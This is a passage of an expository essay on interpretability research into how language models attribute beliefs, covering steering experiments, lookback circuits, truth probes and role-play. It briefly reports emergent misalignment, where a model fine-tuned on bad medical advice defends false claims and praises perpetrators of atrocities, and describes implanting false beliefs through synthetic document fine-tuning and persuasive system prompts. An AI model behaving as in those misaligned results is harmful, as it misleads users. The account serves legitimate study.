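To make the edit with $\alpha = 0.25$, call the new second number $b$. The first number has no effect on $Ax'$, so it stays at −1, and we only have to minimise

$$(b + 1)^2 + 0.25\,(b - 1)^2$$

The minimum is at $b = -0.6$, which gives the edited state $(-1, -0.6)$. The model still represents the pitcher as holding almond milk, but now it represents Noor as believing this too. If it answers from the second number, it will output "almond". With $\alpha = 4$, the minimum is at $b = 0.6$, and the edit is too weak to change the answer. In the real models, a very small $\alpha$ was also a problem, because it changed the state so much that they often printed neither "a" nor "b".

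Aoki and Kawahara also ran a control in which they moved the state towards $y$ instead of $z$. In the example this does nothing, since $Ax$ already equals $y$. In practice the map is imperfect on new stories, so even this edit can flip some answers. They subtracted these flips from the others:

$$\text{net effect} = \text{Flip}_{\text{true}} - \text{Flip}_{\text{false}}$$

The first term is the proportion of answers that flipped to "almond" when they aimed at $z$, and the second is the proportion that did so when they aimed at $y$.

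They repeated this for every fifth layer and for eleven values of $\alpha$. The net effect was mostly zero in early layers and larger in later ones. It peaked at layer 75 in both models, reaching 0.23 in Llama and 0.20 in Qwen. They treat a net effect of 1 as perfect agreement with simulation theory, and conclude that the theory "may partially explain" how the models attribute beliefs, but that the models may also use other mechanisms, such as heuristics.

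### How much the result shows

Each model had about 40 test stories, so 0.23 means that the edit flipped nine more answers than the control. This was the best result from 176 combinations of layer and strength. In the most favourable case, nine answers flipped only under the edit and none flipped only under the control. If the edit and the control were equally likely to flip an answer, a split like that would occur about once in 512 attempts, so the chance of finding it at least once in 176 attempts is at most about one in three. The true chance is probably much lower because many of the combinations flipped no answers, but it is hard to say how much lower without the results for individual stories.

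Some combinations had negative effects, as low as −0.10 in Llama and −0.12 in Qwen, meaning that the control flipped more answers than the edit did. With the same $\alpha$, Llama's net effect was 0.15 at layer 45 and −0.10 at layer 40, and it is hard to see why a model would simulate Noor at one layer and do the reverse at the other. But Qwen's effect at layer 75 was at least 0.10 for five neighbouring values of $\alpha$, and layer 75 also had the largest effect in Llama. This makes luck a less likely explanation, although the neighbouring values are not independent confirmations, because they produce similar edits to the same 40 stories.

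Aoki and Kawahara had already tested simulation theory on models' internal representations in a paper in Japanese, *大規模言語モデルは他者の心をシミュレートしているか* ("Are large language models simulating the minds of others?"). They found no positive evidence for it and reported limits of commonly used interventions. They deserve credit for publishing these findings, which are also a reason to replicate the later, weakly positive result.

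The map's size is another reason for doubt. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 numbers at each position, so $A$ has about 67 million entries, and the researchers fitted them to fewer than 160 stories. A map that large can match its training stories almost perfectly even if the states have no real relation. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, and their control should catch some of the errors on new stories, but neither shows that applying the map is anything like taking a perspective.

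All the stories used to fit the map were false-belief stories, and this may be the more serious problem. In the two-number example, every training story has $x = (-1, 1)$ and $y = (1, 0)$. The map that copies Noor's belief fits these perfectly, but so does one that takes the contents of the pitcher and reverses them, ignoring Noor altogether. Ridge regression prefers small entries, so with a very small $\lambda$ it would settle on an even mixture of the two:

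$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the edited state is about $(0.33, -0.33)$. The edit has changed both what the model takes to be in the pitcher and what it takes Noor to believe. Its answer about Noor would flip just as before, so the experimenter couldn't tell that the map was only half about her.

The location of the peak also suggests a less interesting explanation. Layer 75 is five layers from the end, and at the last token the model is about to print its answer. By then it has probably settled on an answer, and its state may mostly reflect that choice. The state $z$ comes from a text whose answer is "almond", so moving towards it may change the answer directly, without affecting how the model worked out what Noor believes. That would be compatible with any rival view.

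The second-person texts are also a questionable stand-in for the model's own reasoning. Their question, "Do you believe the milk pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk?", is still about someone's belief. If the model applies rules about seeing and believing to Noor, it can apply the same rules to a barista called "you", and the states will be similar because the same theory produced both. So even a net effect of 1 would show only that the two states hold their answers in closely related forms and that the model uses this when it answers about Noor, which is not enough to establish simulation.

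Aoki and Kawahara acknowledge as a limitation that they assumed a linear relation between the states. If the relation isn't linear, their method would miss part of it, so the small effect is not good evidence against simulation either.

### Controls that would help

Most of these problems have fairly cheap remedies:

| Change to the experiment | What it would help rule out |
|---|---|
| Choose the layer and $\alpha$ on some stories, then test on several hundred others | The peak is luck |
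| Fit the map to shuffled pairs, so that Noor's state goes with another story's $y$ | Any map of this size would do as well |
| Fit the map to true-belief stories too | The map reverses the real state of things |
| Aim at the $z$ of an unrelated story | The edit favours the new state of things in general |
| Replace "Noor" with "Maya" instead of "you" | The model's own place in the story makes no difference |
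| Ask the second-person barista what is in the pitcher, not what "you" believe | Rules about belief produce both states |

If the version with Maya gave the same net effect as the one with "you", the map would only be relating two barista stories of different lengths, and there would be no reason to call it perspective-taking. The last change matters most for distinguishing simulation from theory. A simulator should pass through a state about the milk before answering about Noor, so a plain question about the milk is the right comparison.

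None of these changes would test whether the model re-runs its own reasoning, because the answer "oat" is already in the story. Testing this would require a question like the one about the guest with the nut allergy, and edits to the middle layers, before the model has computed an answer.

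## What circuit tracing finds in false-belief stories

Researchers can follow a piece of information through a model by repeating activation patching at successive layers and words. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025; published at ICLR 2026) to work out how three language models answer questions about characters' beliefs.

The researchers wrote their own stories because patching needs pairs of texts that differ in one detail, and many existing stories stop making sense when a detail changes. In one BigToM story, for example, someone opens a gate and the water floods out. If the gate stays shut, the rest of the story makes no sense.

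In one of their typical stories, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. It should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains, because in the basic version neither character knows what the other is doing.

Of the fifteen models tested, only Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, all in their chat versions, were right more than 80 percent of the time both in this version of the story and in one where characters can sometimes see each other. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, including only stories that the model answered correctly. Names, containers and contents were drawn at random from lists.

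### From order of appearance to an answer

A model reads the story before the question. It can't prepare an answer to every possible question, but it can label what it reads so that the right piece is easy to find later. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant puts one copy of a number on the hook with the coat and gives the guest another copy, which is later used to find the coat.

Prakash and colleagues found a similar arrangement in all three models and named it the *lookback mechanism*. They call the copy on the hook the address, the guest's copy the pointer, and the coat the payload. The labels record order of appearance: Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and likewise for the drinks. To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model takes these steps:

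1. At the words "Carla" and "cup" in the story, it marks Carla as the second character and the cup as the second object.
2. It copies both markers to the word "coffee", where it also keeps a marker for coffee as the second drink. This binds the three together.
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the words that mention them there, and then to the last token, the colon after "Answer".
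4. At the last token, it looks for the drink that has the same two markers and brings back that drink's own marker, "second drink".
5. It uses this marker to find the word "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

Attention heads carry out the last two steps. A head computes a *query* $q$ from the current position and a *key* $k_j$ from each earlier position $j$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share of attention that goes to position $j$ is

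$$w_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}$$

Suppose the key at "beer" is (1, 0), for "first drink", and the key at "coffee" is (0, 1), for "second drink". If the pointer at the last token produces the query (0, 5), its dot products with the keys are 0 for beer and 5 for coffee. If we ignore all other words, coffee gets 99.3 percent of the attention, so the head retrieves almost nothing but coffee. With the query (5, 0), it would retrieve beer.

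### An answer that belongs to neither run

To show that the last token holds a pointer before it holds a word, the researchers patched it with an activation from a second story. For Bob and Carla, the pair looks like this:

| Story | First drink | Second drink | Carla believes the cup contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Bob and the bottle, then Carla and the cup | beer | coffee | coffee |
| Donor: Carla and the cup, then Bob and the bottle | tea | another new drink | tea |

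When the researchers patched the last token from a donor story into the original story, anywhere between layers 34 and 52, Llama-3-70B consistently answered "beer". Without the patch, it would have answered "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the donor. The donor story doesn't mention beer, so the patch must have carried over something like "the first one", which Llama then looked up in the original story. When they patched a layer after 56, the answer was "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the last token held the answer as a word.

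This experiment alone doesn't show what the pointer refers to. In the donor story, Carla is also the first character and the cup the first object, so a pointer to either would lead to beer too. Prakash and colleagues conclude from further experiments that the model has moved from the character and object to the drink's own marker by about layer 34.

In one of these experiments, researchers swapped the markers at the words for the characters and objects. When the model was free to recompute everything that followed, its answer mostly stayed the same. When they held the activations at the words for the drinks fixed, the answer switched to the other drink. This is difficult to explain unless the model makes two copies of each marker and compares them later. Recomputing would then change both copies in the same way, so they would still match, but holding the activations fixed would leave one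 copy unchanged and match it to the wrong drink.

For Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, they locate the information as follows:

| Information | Word that holds it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Markers for characters and objects | Their own words in the story | 20–34 |
| The same markers, with the drink's own marker | The drink | 33–38 |
| Pointer to the right drink | Last token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | Last token | after 56 |

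The researchers got similar results in the other two models, but by replacing whole activation vectors. Llama-3-70B was the only model in which they also found a small part of the vector that was enough to produce these effects.

### When one character can see the other

A second set of stories adds two sentences about who can see whom, for example that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. Bob now knows about the coffee, so the model has to connect him with a drink he didn't pour.

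The researchers took a story in which a character cannot see the other and patched in activations from one in which he can. They looked for the answer to change from "unknown" to the drink, and whether it did depended on which words they patched:

| Words patched | Layers where the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Sentences about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| Question and answer | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 on |

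Between layers 24 and 31, patching only one group of words fails, but patching both succeeds. A third lookback would explain this. In it, the model marks the relation between the two characters, keeps one copy of the marker at the sentence about seeing and sends another to the question. Changing only one copy would stop the two from matching. Prakash and colleagues speculate that when the copies match, the model retrieves the marker of the character who was seen, which would let it look up that character's drink.

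The rule that a theory-theorist might recognise here, that people know about what they see, comes from the prompt. It instructs the model that a character forms a belief only by performing an action or observing it, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown". The experiment therefore shows how Llama carries out the rule, but not whether Llama would have applied it without the instruction.

The ability is also limited. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could still answer correctly when no character saw another, but none could do so consistently when the story specified who could see whom.

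### Oat milk again

Nobody in these restaurant stories has a false belief. Carla either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. When the answer is a drink, it is the drink actually in the container, so the model could often answer correctly by identifying that drink and checking whether Carla could know about it.

To study false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used BigToM, including a story about oat milk and almond milk like Noor's. The correct answer was "almond milk", the second of the two options. They replaced Llama-3-70B's activation at the last token with its activation from an unrelated story, where the correct answer was the first option, "thrilling plot". When they patched between layers 33 and 51, the model answered "oat milk". When they patched after layer 59, it answered "thrilling plot", as the lookback account predicts, even though that answer doesn't fit the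 milk story.

They also swapped activations between true-belief and false-belief versions. Swapping them at the sentence about whether the character notices the change reversed the answer up to layer 17, and swapping them at the question reversed it after layer 26. Swapping at both places again worked at every layer. So the model probably uses much the same steps to give Noor's outdated belief as Carla's correct one.

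Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat all their experiments on BigToM. The pointer played the same role as in the restaurant stories but occupied a different part of the activation vector. As in the experiments on belief directions, the mechanism may be the same even though the directions differ, but a patch learned on one kind of story may fail on another.

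### The photograph that is out of date

None of these steps seems specific to minds. To learn whether a model also uses these components for other things, one can compare beliefs with something that represents the world but has no mind. Developmental psychologists have a standard way of making this comparison.

In 1990 the psychologist Debbie Zaitchik introduced the false-photograph task. A child sees someone take an instant photograph of a toy. The toy moves while the picture develops, and the child has to say where it is in the picture. The task works like a false-belief task, with a camera instead of a character. Three-year-olds often named the toy's new place, as they do in false-belief tasks, which suggested that their difficulty with false beliefs was not just about minds. Later researchers found that many autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief task, and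 some took this as evidence for machinery that deals only with minds.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) applied the photograph control to Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models that Prakash and colleagues had studied. The paper is a Dartmouth undergraduate thesis, so its results need replication more than most. Sahin identified a group of attention heads in the middle layers that track whether an earlier representation has diverged from the current state of the world. Interventions showed that these heads affect the model's answer whether the representation is someone's belief or a photograph. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieves the answer.

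We would expect this if models only keep track of links, as in the example of the camera above Noor's counter. Sahin concludes that the results are evidence that the model neither has circuitry specific to minds nor relies on memorised false-belief stories, and suggests that it reuses a general mechanism for detecting such divergence.

The first conclusion is probably too strong as a claim about the whole model. Even if one group of heads serves both tasks, another group, or a few neurons, could serve only beliefs. Two tasks can also rely on the same component to different degrees.

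The photograph is an imperfect match for a belief because it correctly shows what the pitcher held before the swap, while Noor is mistaken about what the pitcher holds now. A sticker on the pitcher that says "oat milk" would be a closer comparison, because it would be wrong after the swap. If the same heads also mattered for the sticker, the case for a general mechanism would be stronger.

Heads that detect divergence are compatible with simulation theory. Someone who simulates Noor has to notice that her information differs from their own, or they wouldn't know there was anything to quarantine. These heads could detect that difference, and an outdated photograph would call for the same kind of detection. But Sahin's result doesn't imply that a simulation follows.

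### Damaging a few weights

Another way to look for machinery specific to reasoning about minds is to damage a model and see which abilities it loses. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* with fourteen small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and one called Jamba. The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* under a new title. *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs*, their university's account of the study carried by Neuroscience News, reports that language models handle social reasoning with "a small, specialized set of internal connections". The preprint gives much better evidence that the set is small than that it is specialized.

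To choose the weights, they estimated how sensitive the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions was to each one. For weight $i$ and $n$ questions, the estimate is

$$H_{ii} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_{k,i}^2$$

where $g_{k,i}$ is how quickly the model's error on question $k$ changes as the weight changes. They took the weights with the highest values and removed from the list those that also ranked highly for ordinary web text. They then set each remaining weight to the average of the unselected weights in its matrix. The changes affected on the order of 0.001 percent of the weights, which for a model with 8 billion weights is about 80,000.

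Wu and colleagues tested the models on two classic kinds of story. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and in the other, someone moves an object while its owner is away. Each kind has a false-belief version and three control versions in which the character knows the truth. Changing the selected weights lowered average accuracy in every model except Jamba, usually by between 6 and 17 points, while random changes to the same number of weights had almost no effect.

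The averages hide what happened to individual versions. This table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the change:

| Model | All eight versions | Bag stays closed (false belief) | Character looks inside the bag (true belief) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 | 42.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat version | 60.8 → 51.7 | 87.5 → 96.0 | 41.0 → 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 38.3 → 38.1 | 18.5 → 54.5 | 58.0 → 45.5 |

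In the first model, the damage seems to remove the ability to attribute false beliefs. The other two models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as if the damage had made them more likely to follow the label regardless of what the character saw. If the damaged component worked out people's beliefs, the effects probably wouldn't differ so much between models.

Most models also became worse at repeating a text word for word, especially a long one, and scored lower on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Scores fell more on business ethics, logical fallacies and moral scenarios than on global facts and high-school mathematics, where some models improved. Wu and colleagues consider the subjects with the largest drops close to theory of mind. But repeating a text is not close to theory of mind, so that loss suggests the models lost something more basic.

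They trace the problem to the way these models encode word order. All except Jamba use *rotary position embedding*, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so a head's score for an earlier word reflects how far back it is. The damaged weights are concentrated where they disturb this encoding most. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, the damage also displaced more than 30 percent of the "attention sinks". These are tokens, usually the first in a text, that receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Heads then attended to irrelevant words, such as commas.

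A model with this kind of damage would have trouble finding anything in a text, including what Noor saw. That fits the lookback account, since lookbacks depend on attention reaching the right word, but Wu and colleagues didn't test lookbacks. Jamba's resilience doesn't establish that rotary embedding is responsible. Jamba lacks rotary embedding, but it also replaces many of its attention layers with a different mechanism, and either difference could explain the result.

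For each model, Wu and colleagues tried a range of proportions of damaged weights and reported the one that hurt theory of mind most, which may make the damage look larger than it is. They also call the effect on ordinary text marginal, but Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.1 to 7.5, so the damage may be less specific than it looks. The study has no matching set of weights selected with questions about recipes or photographs. If damaging those weights hurt theory of mind just as much, there would be no reason to associate either set with minds.

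### Where this leaves simulation and its rivals

These experiments most clearly support the idea that models track beliefs with general machinery. The markers and pointers would be just as useful in a story without minds, and researchers had already found similar markers in models tracking ordinary objects. The experiments give less support to theory-theory. The best candidate for a rule about minds is the lookback for who saw whom, but the prompt supplied that rule. Theory-theorists could still reply that models have learned a general theory of representations, in which a belief or a picture keeps its content until something updates it. This would explain why the same heads handle beliefs and photographs, but such a theory would not be specifically about minds.

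Simulation theorists predict that a model attributes beliefs to characters with the same machinery it uses for its own reading of the story. Testing this requires comparing questions about beliefs with questions about reality, and most of these experiments don't make that comparison. Prakash and colleagues always ask what a character believes and never ask what is in the cup. Sahin mainly compares beliefs with photographs. Wu and colleagues ask both where the keys are and where their owner will look, but they combine the results into one score for each version of a story.

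Steele and colleagues compared belief and reality questions directly and found that both use the same value slot. They think the part of the activation that selects whose colour to report may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they haven't checked whether attention heads use it that way. They also distinguished two ways a belief can get into the slot. If the text states what Anna believes, information about what she could see makes almost no difference, but if the model has to infer her belief from what she saw, changing whom she saw changes the answer 99 percent of the time. A model can therefore skip the step that resembles reasoning about a mind whenever the text states the belief.

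One could easily extend the restaurant experiments by adding the question "What does the cup contain?" and moving the pointer from that question to the one about Carla's belief. If the pointer to "the first one" from the plain question also made the model answer "beer" about Carla, both questions would share the last lookback. This would only show that the model reuses retrieval, which is consistent with every view.

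Testing whether the model reuses its own knowledge or inference requires a different kind of story. Prakash and colleagues drew the contents of their containers from a list, and nothing in the stories depends on what those contents are. Llama doesn't need to know anything about beer to report that Bob thinks the bottle is full of it. For the guest with the nut allergy, it has to infer "safe" from "oat milk". This looks difficult given the timing in the restaurant stories, where the drink's identity reaches the last token only between layers 52 and 56, leaving about 24 layers for any inference from it.

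The model may retrieve the milk earlier when it needs to reason about it, or it may have done part of the reasoning while reading the story. The activation at the words "oat milk" probably already reflects that oats aren't nuts, and a lookback could retrieve this along with the name of the milk. The model would then be using its own knowledge of oats to infer what Noor thinks, without repeating the inference for her. An experimenter could check this by removing "no nuts" from the activation at those words, leaving "oat milk" in place, and asking again whether Noor thinks the milk is safe.

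## Whether own beliefs and attributed beliefs change together

On the simulation view, a model's knowledge about oats should affect what it expects Noor to conclude, but working out what Noor thinks should not change the model's own beliefs. Researchers have come closest to testing the second prediction, called quarantine, by having models play historical figures with outdated beliefs. They also have good methods for changing a model's knowledge, but have mostly used them to study the model's own conclusions.

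### Measuring what a model treats as true

In most of these experiments, the model's "own belief" means its world knowledge, which researchers measure with a truth probe. They train the probe on the residual stream at the last token of short statements that are uncontroversially true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Germany."

The probe's raw score depends on the model, the layer and even the format of the prompt, so a raw score of 2 means little by itself. One remedy is to rescale it:

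$$\text{calibrated score} = \frac{s - m_F}{m_T - m_F}$$

Here $s$ is the raw score of a statement, and $m_F$ and $m_T$ are the average raw scores of known false and known true statements. After rescaling, a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. For example, if the averages are −3 and 5 and a statement's raw score rises from −2 to −1.6, it has moved 0.4 out of 8, or 0.05 of the way from false to true.

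### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied truth probes to models playing fifteen historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they compared 120 false statements the persona would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, a difference between the two sets that appears only when the model plays Darwin must be related to the role, or at least to the text that sets it up.

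The methods for inducing personas ranged from a description in the prompt to fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B spoke as the character in 98 percent of its answers to questions about who it was. Yet the falsehoods the persona would have believed moved only 0.05 towards "true" on the calibrated scale, and 0.04 in Qwen 3 8B.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues used *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Their misaligned Llama had learned from bad medical advice. They also tested whether the models would stand by a false claim. They wrote the claim into the model's side of a conversation, then either challenged it or asked a question whose answer depends on it. These are the results for Llama:

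| | Persona fine-tuning | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards "true" | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Defends the claim when challenged | 14% | 56% |
| Reasons from the claim afterwards | 34% | 82% |

Models playing a persona often withdrew a claim without dropping the role, as if Darwin had given up the aether but was still Darwin.

The 0.28 figure comes from the two most affected of thirteen categories, statements denying historical atrocities and statements praising the people responsible for them. The average over all thirteen is about 0.11 for Llama and 0.04 for Qwen, so by that measure misalignment moved Qwen no further than persona fine-tuning did. The average understates the shift a little because some of the categories are controls, such as facts about geography, that nobody expected to move. The misaligned models also defended false claims in the control categories at high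 rates, so defending a claim isn't good evidence that they had come to believe it. But the main finding about personas, that a model can speak fluently for someone with false beliefs while its representation of those beliefs hardly changes, doesn't depend on the comparison.

### The difference that remained

The personas did leave a trace. This table shows how far the raw scores of different statements changed in one layer of Llama when it took on a persona:

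| Statement | Persona in the prompt | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the persona would agree | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| True, but too modern for the persona to know | −1.73 | −1.18 |
| False, and the persona would reject it | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| False, but the persona would believe it | −0.91 | −0.07 |

The scores fell for all the statements, including truths that Darwin and a modern reader would both accept, so the general drop probably reflects the changed prompt and not new doubts. But they fell least for falsehoods the persona would have believed. In the layer Sturgeon and colleagues used for their main comparison, the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods was 0.86 with a prompt and 0.93 with fine-tuning, and it was positive for all fifteen personas. These gaps are in raw scores, so they can't be compared with the 0.05 above. In another layer, where they rescaled the gap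 by the distance between rejected falsehoods and accepted truths, fine-tuning produced a gap of about 0.08.

It is tempting to see this as a small leak from Darwin's beliefs into the model's own. Some of the controls make that less convincing. In one version of the experiment, the researchers induced the persona with up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life. They then replaced these with other material:

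| Material before the statement | Gap in Llama | Gap in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the right person | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| Facts about the other personas | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Text from Wikipedia | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Facts generated in the style of Wikipedia | 0.33 | −2.24 |

In Llama, the wrong people's biographies produced three quarters of the effect. The gap was no larger with 32 facts than with ten, although the model identified itself as the right person twice as often with 32. In Qwen, one set of irrelevant facts moved the gap almost twice as far as the right biography did, in the opposite direction. Much of the apparent leak may therefore be a reaction to having other text in the context. Sturgeon and colleagues ran these controls only for the biographical facts, and the gaps from prompts and fine-tuning could have a different cause.

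If Darwin's outlook had affected the model's own beliefs, the model should also have lost some confidence in truths he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with statements such as the germ theory of disease, which a persona from before the 1850s would have rejected. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning did not lower the model's confidence in these statements any more than in truths the persona would have accepted.

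A more intensive method called Open Character Training had more effect. It trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook, and then on descriptions the model writes of itself as that character. Afterwards, Llama's scores for falsehoods the character believes rose relative to falsehoods it rejects, and its scores for truths the character rejects fell relative to truths it accepts. Llama also defended the character's false beliefs 62 percent of the time. The fall in scores for rejected truths appeared only with a probe retrained on the altered model, so it is less certain than the rise. Still, enough training in a role may start to change what the model treats as true, whereas a prompt apparently doesn't.

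The researchers also trained a probe to tell believed falsehoods from rejected ones. It was 95 percent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to that of the truth probe, with a cosine of −0.003. We would expect this if the model represents what Darwin would accept without marking it as true. But the experiments on belief directions showed that the angle between two directions reveals little about the machinery behind them. The probe may also not be detecting anyone's opinion. The researchers created the believed falsehoods by asking for superseded theories and the rejected ones by asking for things like invented historical events, so a probe could learn to recognise an old theory without representing who held it.

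### Speaking as Darwin and thinking about Noor

The persona results fit the prediction that a simulator quarantines other people's beliefs from its own, but successful quarantine doesn't favour simulation over its rivals. The results also come from a different task. A model playing Darwin has to produce only his words, and the rest of the conversation need not include the modern view. In Noor's story, the narrator reports what is really in the pitcher, and the model has to keep that information available while it answers questions about Noor. Zhu and colleagues could look for two conflicting beliefs in the same activations only because their stories contained both points of view.

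If the persona selection model is right, the two tasks differ even more, because asking the assistant to be Darwin replaces one character with another. Nobody is stating the assistant's beliefs during the role-play, so they aren't being kept separate from Darwin's. Role-play can test whether the knowledge in the weights survives the change of character.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared playing a role with writing about one. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google, yes-or-no questions with both possible answers, and trained a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After a short exchange in which the user declared that it was opposite day, a simple version of the probe scored the wrong answers as factual. It had apparently learned which answer the assistant was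 expected to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to rely on something that stays the same when the expected answer changes.

For a set of questions, they then computed a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \left[\phi(q, \text{right}) - \phi(q, \text{wrong})\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score for a question with that answer. The margin is positive when right answers score higher and negative when wrong ones do. In one scripted conversation, the assistant discusses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the margin for questions about these subjects had become negative, while the margin for basic science had hardly changed. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin went back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

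Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. After the assistant wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story barely moved. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name. This suggests that a model separates a character's claims from its own beliefs better when it describes the character than when it speaks as the character. The comparison is loose, because the stories and conversations differed in more than their form, and Lampinen and colleagues didn't ask what anyone in the stories believed. Still, the difference is a good reason not to use role-play as a substitute for belief attribution.

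These reversals are harder to reconcile with the tiny shifts in the historical personas. The difference may arise because the conversations contained the claims the probe later tested, whereas a prompt that introduces Darwin needn't mention the aether. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found something similar without role-play. They had Claude write system prompts that argued as convincingly as possible for a false claim, and a standard truth probe then usually classified the false claim as true and the corresponding fact as false. If this explanation is right, the probe responds to what the text asserts, and whose opinion it is may matter less.

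### What else moves a truth probe

That would be sensible behaviour if the probe responded only to relevant assertions. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, a preprint that later appeared at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how far it does. They gave models with 7 and 13 billion weights a premise followed by a conclusion, for example that four children are playing in some water and that the children are wet. For each conclusion they compared the probe's output with and without the premise:

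$$\text{premise effect} = p(\text{conclusion after premise}) - p(\text{conclusion alone})$$

Relevant premises mostly shifted the probes' outputs in the right direction. One probe on Llama-2-7B assigned school-science conclusions an average probability of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. The researchers then replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters. For probes trained on conclusions without premises, this irrelevant text often changed the output about as much as the real premises had. Probes trained on text that included premises did better, but irrelevant text still had at least roughly half the effect of relevant text.

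The researchers divided each error by the premise effect, so items on which the real premise had little effect could make the errors look large. Even so, a small shift in a truth probe isn't enough to establish a change of belief, and the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods is a small shift that appeared when the context changed.

Critics of such probes have also asked whose beliefs they measure. Schouten and colleagues describe the worry that a probe might track what people commonly believe, or what someone mentioned in the text would believe, and they left specific people out of their materials partly for this reason. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their own probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and their results give some reason for concern. After persona fine-tuning, believed falsehoods, such as statements about the aether, scored 0.43 on Llama's calibrated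 scale. This was a rise of only 0.05, so they started at about 0.38, already more than a third of the way to "true". They may have scored this high because they resemble statements in serious books. Prompt format also shifts the scores, so it could account for some of this.

A finding by Schouten and colleagues is more encouraging for testing simulation theory. They moved Llama-2-13B's activations at a premise along the truth direction towards "false". Conclusions that followed from the premise became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and conclusions that contradicted it became more probable. The model therefore seems to use this direction, or something closely tied to it, when it draws inferences.

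A simulator would need to treat "the pitcher holds oat milk" as true while reasoning as Noor. An experimenter could shift that premise towards "false" and see whether the model becomes less sure that Noor thinks the milk is safe, just as it would become less sure that the milk is safe if it were reasoning for itself. It would be difficult to alter the content of her belief without making the model doubt that she holds it.

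### A test of joint change

To test influence in the other direction, from the model's own knowledge to the beliefs it attributes, the experimenter changes a fact in the weights and asks the model what a character with some further belief of their own will infer.

One of the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted makes a convenient example. They trained models to believe that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the right temperature is about 350°F. Suppose that Priya's oven reaches 500°F, but she thinks it stops at 400°F. If the model uses its own knowledge of baking to work out what she will conclude, its answers should change like this:

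| Question | Before the change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Can an oven that stops at 400°F bake an ordinary cake? | yes | no |
| Can Priya's oven bake one? | yes | yes |
| Does Priya think her oven can? | yes | no |
| Does she think so if her only cookbook says 350°F? | yes | yes |

The second question tests for egocentric answers. A model that attributed its own judgement of her oven to Priya would still answer yes. To answer no, it has to combine her mistaken belief about the oven with its own new belief about cakes. The last question tests whether the model now expects everyone to reach the same conclusion, regardless of what they have read.

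A useful measure would be how far the attributed conclusion moves relative to the model's own:

$$\text{joint change} = \frac{\text{change in the answer about Priya}}{\text{change in the model's own answer}}$$

Suppose that on questions about ovens, the probability a model gives that a 400-degree oven is too cool rises from 0.05 to 0.85. On questions about Priya, the probability it gives that she will think hers is too cool rises from 0.05 to 0.75. The joint change is the second rise divided by the first, 0.70 / 0.80, or about 0.88. A value near zero would suggest that the model has a separate store of knowledge about what people infer.

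A brief search found no knowledge-editing studies that included such a question, although one may exist. This is surprising, because asking one is the most direct test of whether own and attributed beliefs change together, and most of the necessary work has been done.

### Changing the model's own belief first

The test is informative only if the model's own belief changes. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a fact: arguing for it in the prompt, editing particular weights, and fine-tuning the model on about 40,000 generated documents, such as textbooks and news articles, written as if the fact were true. The last method is called *synthetic document fine-tuning*.

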